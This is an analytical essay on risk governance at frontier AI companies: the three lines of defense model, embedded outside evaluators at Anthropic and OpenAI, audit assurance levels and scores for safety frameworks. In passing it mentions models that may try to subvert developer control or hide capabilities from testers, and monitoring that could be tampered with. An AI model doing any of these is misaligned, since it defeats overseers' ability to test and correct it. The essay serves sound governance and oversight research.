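Outside evaluators often used to see only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because a dangerous model could cause harm while the company is still using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, which a test of the finished model does not cover. Schuett makes the same complaint about snapshots, but Apollo Research's remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the company.

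*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how much an outside audit establishes.

| Level | Length | Main access | Cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | Requests to several versions of one system, and some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
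| 2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to key systems, safety documents and staff | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, relevant staff and internal safety discussions | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

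Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider the two highest levels not yet feasible. The board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. The public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over redactions.

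Brundage and colleagues argue that internal audit alone is not independent enough to provide credible assurance. Schuett is a co-author, under the name Jonas Freund, though co-authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in a paper. The two positions are compatible because Schuett wants internal audit to inform directors, who can question the auditors and see the evidence, while Brundage and colleagues are concerned with people outside the company, who can do neither.

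In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators know about the company's systems and what the company knows. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR publishes its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

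METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

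Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish what it finds. Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line for banks, made up of supervisors and external auditors who work closely with internal audit. METR provides some of that outside scrutiny but lacks the supervisors' legal power.

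OpenAI followed in November with narrower pilots. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them. Their agreement, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), lets them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, with findings for both the company and the public.

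NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. Before the pilots began, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such schemes may achieve little if the findings don't influence the company's decisions.

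Outside evaluators embedded in a company weaken Schuett's case against relying on outsiders, because they can learn the context, see confidential information and stay for months. Internal audit still has the advantage of being permanent and having a duty to report to the board. It could also make the outsiders more useful by taking their unredacted findings to the directors. Schuett argues that internal and outside assurance need to be coordinated in this way, since a board that receives many unconnected reports may tire of them and still miss a gap that none of them covers. The EU's code of practice allows such an arrangement.

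An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Developers covered by the law will not be able to discontinue the audits after an unwelcome report, as they could under a voluntary arrangement.

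## Whether the model reduces risk, and how far AI companies follow it

Schuett expects the three lines model to have two safety benefits besides giving the board better information. It could close gaps in risk coverage and expose risk management practices that look good on paper but don't work. He calls his discussion of these benefits theoretical because there is no robust evidence to base it on.

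### Gaps in risk coverage

A gap in risk coverage is a risk that nobody manages, or that the person responsible cannot manage effectively. A gap can arise because two teams each rely on the other to handle a risk, because the risk is too diffuse for anyone to feel responsible for it, or because the person in charge lacks the expertise, information or time. The company may then underestimate the danger of a system and release it with too few safeguards.

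Under the model, the people closest to a risk manage it with help from the second line, and internal audit looks for anything they missed. Clear assignments help only with risks that somebody has already identified, so the company still depends on people who actively search for new ones.

One objection is that gaps in risk coverage may be rare, or may concern only minor risks because companies have already dealt with the big ones. In response, Schuett cites the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, some of them classified as moderate or severe. He thinks gaps probably contributed to some of these incidents but concedes that there is no public data on this. The database doesn't establish why the incidents happened. If an incident happened because the person known to be responsible did the job badly, assigning responsibility more clearly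 would not have prevented it.

Schuett argues that a company needs both the right people and the right structure, in reply to the objection that the people may matter more. He is right that capable people can overlook a risk when each of them thinks it is someone else's responsibility. But a lab with thirty employees could probably settle who does what in a weekly meeting, without three lines. His argument for structure is stronger at larger companies, where fewer people know what everyone else is doing.

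In the preprint, Schuett thought it "likely" that the model would help uncover some gaps that would otherwise go unnoticed, but in the published article he calls this "plausible". His argument hardly changed, so he seems to have become more cautious about the same reasoning. Even the preprint's claim was modest, because "some gaps" could mean a few unimportant ones.

### Practices that look good on paper

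Risk management can fail even when everyone knows their job. A company may rely on a single list of harms to find many kinds of risk, or fail to expect that someone will try to steal an unreleased model. Risk managers may overestimate the dangers that come to mind most easily. Schuett also mentions an employee who fills in the wrong line of a risk register. Internal auditors would look for such faults and report them to the board, which could press management to fix them.

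Companies might answer that these faults occur mostly when little is at stake, since they assess their most advanced models extensively before release. Schuett doubts that their care increases enough with the stakes. In the published article, he adds that Anthropic had described its own difficulties in evaluating models. This supports his doubt better than the incident database does, because it concerns the tests that a leading company relies on. However, Anthropic found those difficulties without using the three lines model.

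Companies might also say that some of their staff already do the work of internal auditors. As far as Schuett knows, these employees' main job is not checking risk management, and they are not independent of management.

Schuett considers this one of the best arguments for the model, but the argument depends almost entirely on internal audit. A company could get most of the benefit by hiring auditors who report to the board, without reorganising the first two lines.

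### What the studies show

Schuett asks whether the model helps companies reduce risks to an acceptable level, keep managers and directors aware of the main risks, and comply with the rules. He found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole does this, and quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya, who wrote in 2018 that its effectiveness was "untested".

There is some evidence that internal audit reduces risk. Carcello and colleagues (2020) surveyed 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited ones in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. This is a good design because units in the same company share a board and much of their culture. But going through an audit may make managers believe risk has fallen when it hasn't. Auditors also tend to choose the riskiest units, which have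 the most room to improve.

Other studies link internal audit to stronger internal controls and to preventing and detecting fraud. These results may not apply to the harms that concern Schuett, because a company usually wants to catch an employee who steals from it but may profit from a product that harms strangers.

Andersen, Sax and Giannozzi (2022) studied the 500 largest companies in Denmark. Those that followed first and second line practices more closely tended to perform better financially. The study covers the two lines that research on internal audit leaves out, but it cannot establish that the practices caused the better results. Well-managed companies may both follow the practices and perform well, and profitable ones can afford more risk staff. Financial performance is also a poor measure of safety when people outside the company bear the harm.

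Schuett treats the model's history as weak evidence both for and against its effectiveness. The model did not prevent past scandals, but the companies involved may have implemented it badly. Companies may also keep using it out of habit, so its popularity is only weak evidence that it works.

Schuett offers three reasons why better evidence is scarce. Researchers can't randomly assign companies to use the three lines of defense model. The model is so flexible that two companies may both claim to use it and do different things. And researchers may prefer to study financial performance because most practitioners care about that most. In the preprint, Schuett called these reasons "rather speculative" and credited GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with the point that different versions of the three lines of defense model are hard to compare. He dropped both remarks from the published article.

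Catastrophes are also too rare for researchers to test the model by counting them. Suppose ten AI companies each face a 2% chance of a catastrophe every year, and the model halves that chance at the five that adopt it. A study comparing the two groups would need roughly 500 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would have to measure something more frequent instead, such as how many deliberately planted faults a company's reviewers find.

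There still seems to be no study of how the whole model affects risk. Newer work on AI companies is more about design. For example, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how to set up the third line and notes that assurance inside these companies has received comparatively little attention.

Schuett doubts that evidence from other industries would show whether the model reduces risk at AI companies, since they do more research and AI can cause a wider range of harm. He would rather ask how to implement the model effectively than whether it is effective. But a company also needs evidence to know which way of implementing it works, so it faces the same problem.

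### Shared responsibility, false security and cost

Davies and Zhivitskaya report a common complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". If this is right, the three lines could cause the gaps Schuett hopes they will close. Engineers may test less carefully because they know risk staff will test again, and risk staff may count on the auditors. The board may feel safer than it should because there are three lines, as the British parliamentary commission concluded about banks.

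Extra reviewers can reduce or increase the number of missed faults, depending on how careful they are and whether they make the same mistakes. If one careful reviewer misses 20% of serious faults, three equally careful reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated will together miss only 0.8%. If each becomes careless because of the other two and misses 50%, together they will still miss only 12.5%, as long as their mistakes are unrelated. But if these careless reviewers all rely on the same test results, they may miss the same faults. Up to 50% could then get through, compared with 20% for one careful reviewer.

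A company can therefore tolerate some carelessness if each line gathers its own evidence, but it gains little from three lines that rely on the same report. Schuett accepts that the criticisms identify real shortcomings, but he doesn't think they discredit the model, and he notes that it has improved over the years. However, the 2020 revision may have made the lines less independent, because it lets companies blend the first two.

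The three lines model also costs money and slows decisions. For catastrophic risks, Schuett would rather have two teams do the same work than leave a gap in coverage. This makes sense if the company can hire enough people. But few people can test an AI model for dangerous capabilities, and each one who moves to the second line is no longer available to build safeguards.

Schuett is sceptical of most of the side benefits that might offset the cost of adopting the model. Some regulators and courts might see a company that uses it as more responsible, but most people have never heard of it. He doubts that it would make much difference to hiring or to research labs' current borrowing costs. That leaves safety as the main reason to adopt the model, but evidence that it improves safety is missing.

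### Models with four or five lines

Some critics would add more lines. Arndorfer and Minto, for example, added a fourth line for banks, made up of supervisors and external auditors. Several scholars and organisations gradually developed the five lines of assurance model, which gives the board and chief executive a larger role.

Schuett keeps three lines of defense. He notes, citing Davies and Zhivitskaya, that more lines could overcomplicate the model and that companies and regulators did not want structural changes. He adds that the alternatives are far less popular. Popularity is a weak argument for a model whose effectiveness nobody has tested, although a familiar model is easier to explain to new staff.

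The choice between three and four lines may matter less than it seems, because the 2020 version of the three lines model already includes the governing body and external assurance providers, without numbering them as lines. An AI company could follow that version and still work closely with outside auditors. But it could not itself create the most valuable part of the fourth line, a supervisor with legal power.

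### Doubts about risk management for advanced AI

Few critics have addressed Schuett's article directly, but more have asked whether established risk management suits advanced AI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. AI companies may not get that chance, because some harms could be global or irreversible and new capabilities may arrive before the safeguards do. A model might also hide its capabilities from testers. Stelling and colleagues conclude that AI may need more proactive methods, but they still use practices from aviation, nuclear power and finance as their benchmark.

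The standards themselves may be part of the problem. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, criticises risk management standards as often abstract, not designed for the most advanced AI, and slow to change. The current edition of ISO 31000, for example, dates from 2018. The initiative recommends combining such standards with frontier safety frameworks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists conflicts with established frameworks among the unsolved problems, along with practices that experts agree on but companies implement poorly.

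ERM was also unfamiliar to many of the people who would have to use it. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked experts from AI companies, academia and civil society about 50 safety practices. ERM had the highest share of "I don't know" answers, at 26%, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025). The initiative collected 831 proposed measures against AI risks from 13 documents and found that many very different measures could be labeled "risk management". It warns that a company could do almost anything about AI risks and claim to be managing them. The three lines model can be abused in the same way, because a company can label its existing teams as lines without changing what they do.

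### What AI companies have promised

When Schuett wrote, neither the big tech companies nor the research labs seemed to have adopted the model. The big tech companies did not mention it in their filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

Ben Robinson and James Ginns wrote *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies*, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in July 2024. They found risk management at these companies ad hoc and fragmented, according to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *GPT-4o*, a summary that is not fully reliable because a chatbot wrote it. They recommended that companies try the three lines model and create a central risk team under a chief risk officer. They also proposed that governments legally require risk management offices and internal audit, whereas Schuett's article focuses on voluntary adoption.

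Working at SaferAI, which Campos founded, Stelling and colleagues produced the most detailed assessment of what companies have promised. They scored the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. A framework received 0% if it did not mention a practice, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment, and 100% for an exemplary one. The median for risk governance was 20%, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. Several of the criteria correspond to parts of the three lines model.

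| Part of the three lines model | What the framework should describe | Companies at 10% or below | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Owners for each risk | 7 of 12 | Microsoft, 75% |
| Second line | An executive risk officer | 8 of 12 | Anthropic, 75% |
| Second line | A central risk team | 10 of 12 | NVIDIA, 50% |
| Second line | People who challenge management's decisions | 7 of 12 | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% |
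| Third line | Internal audit | 9 of 12 | Microsoft, 50% |
| Governing body | A risk committee of the board | 9 of 12 | OpenAI and Naver, 90% |

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit. Even the better scores reflect limited promises. Microsoft mentions independent internal audit, but it is unclear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check procedures. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, promises internal audits of compliance with its policy, which may not show whether its safeguards work. Anthropic committed to roughly annual reviews by outsiders, but only of procedure. Such a review would have missed the reused test attempts in the earlier example.

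Some roles are hard to place in the three lines model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release AI models, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belongs to the first or the second line. The officer would probably belong to the first line under Schuett's test for lawyers, because the officer has the power to decide. If so, Anthropic's high score for a risk officer is not evidence that it has an executive whose job is to challenge such decisions.

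OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to a second line because it reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. However, OpenAI's framework gives internal audit no role, so the committee may have to rely on the same leaders for information.

A company that copied its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, which is further above the median than in any other part of the assessment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance roles from older industries now, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. This supports Schuett's view that the three lines model is a practical option. But every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Without a clear limit on risk, the second line cannot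 show that a release is too risky, and internal audit cannot show that management ignored the limit.

### Promises and practice

These scores measure published commitments, not what companies do. Meta scored zero on internal audit because its framework gives internal auditors no role in managing catastrophic AI risks, though the company may still have such auditors. Companies can also do less than they promise. xAI committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

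Scoring documents alone can also produce surprising rankings. Meta scored 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers other evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which received the second-highest governance score. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scores are too generous.

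Companies have also changed their commitments. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils that would review its decisions, but the September 2025 version mentions only an "appropriate governance function". In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and published its reasons. Anthropic's governance score of 49% applies to its May 2025 policy, so the score is no longer a reliable guide to its current commitments.

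Laws may narrow the gap between what AI companies promise and what they do. California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for violating a framework the developer wrote itself. This encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer. The EU's code of practice leaves its signatories less room to be vague because it specifies which responsibilities they must assign.

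The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a newer assessment that uses broader evidence but gives less detail about who is responsible for what within each company. It ranks Anthropic first overall, partly for its governance, and finds that OpenAI leads on risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A higher rank doesn't show that a company has created a second line of defense or given its auditors access to its models.

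Schuett suggested interviewing or surveying AI companies' staff about their risk management, though he expected confidentiality to be a major obstacle. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI are better placed to do this, provided the companies let them study decision-making as well as model behavior.
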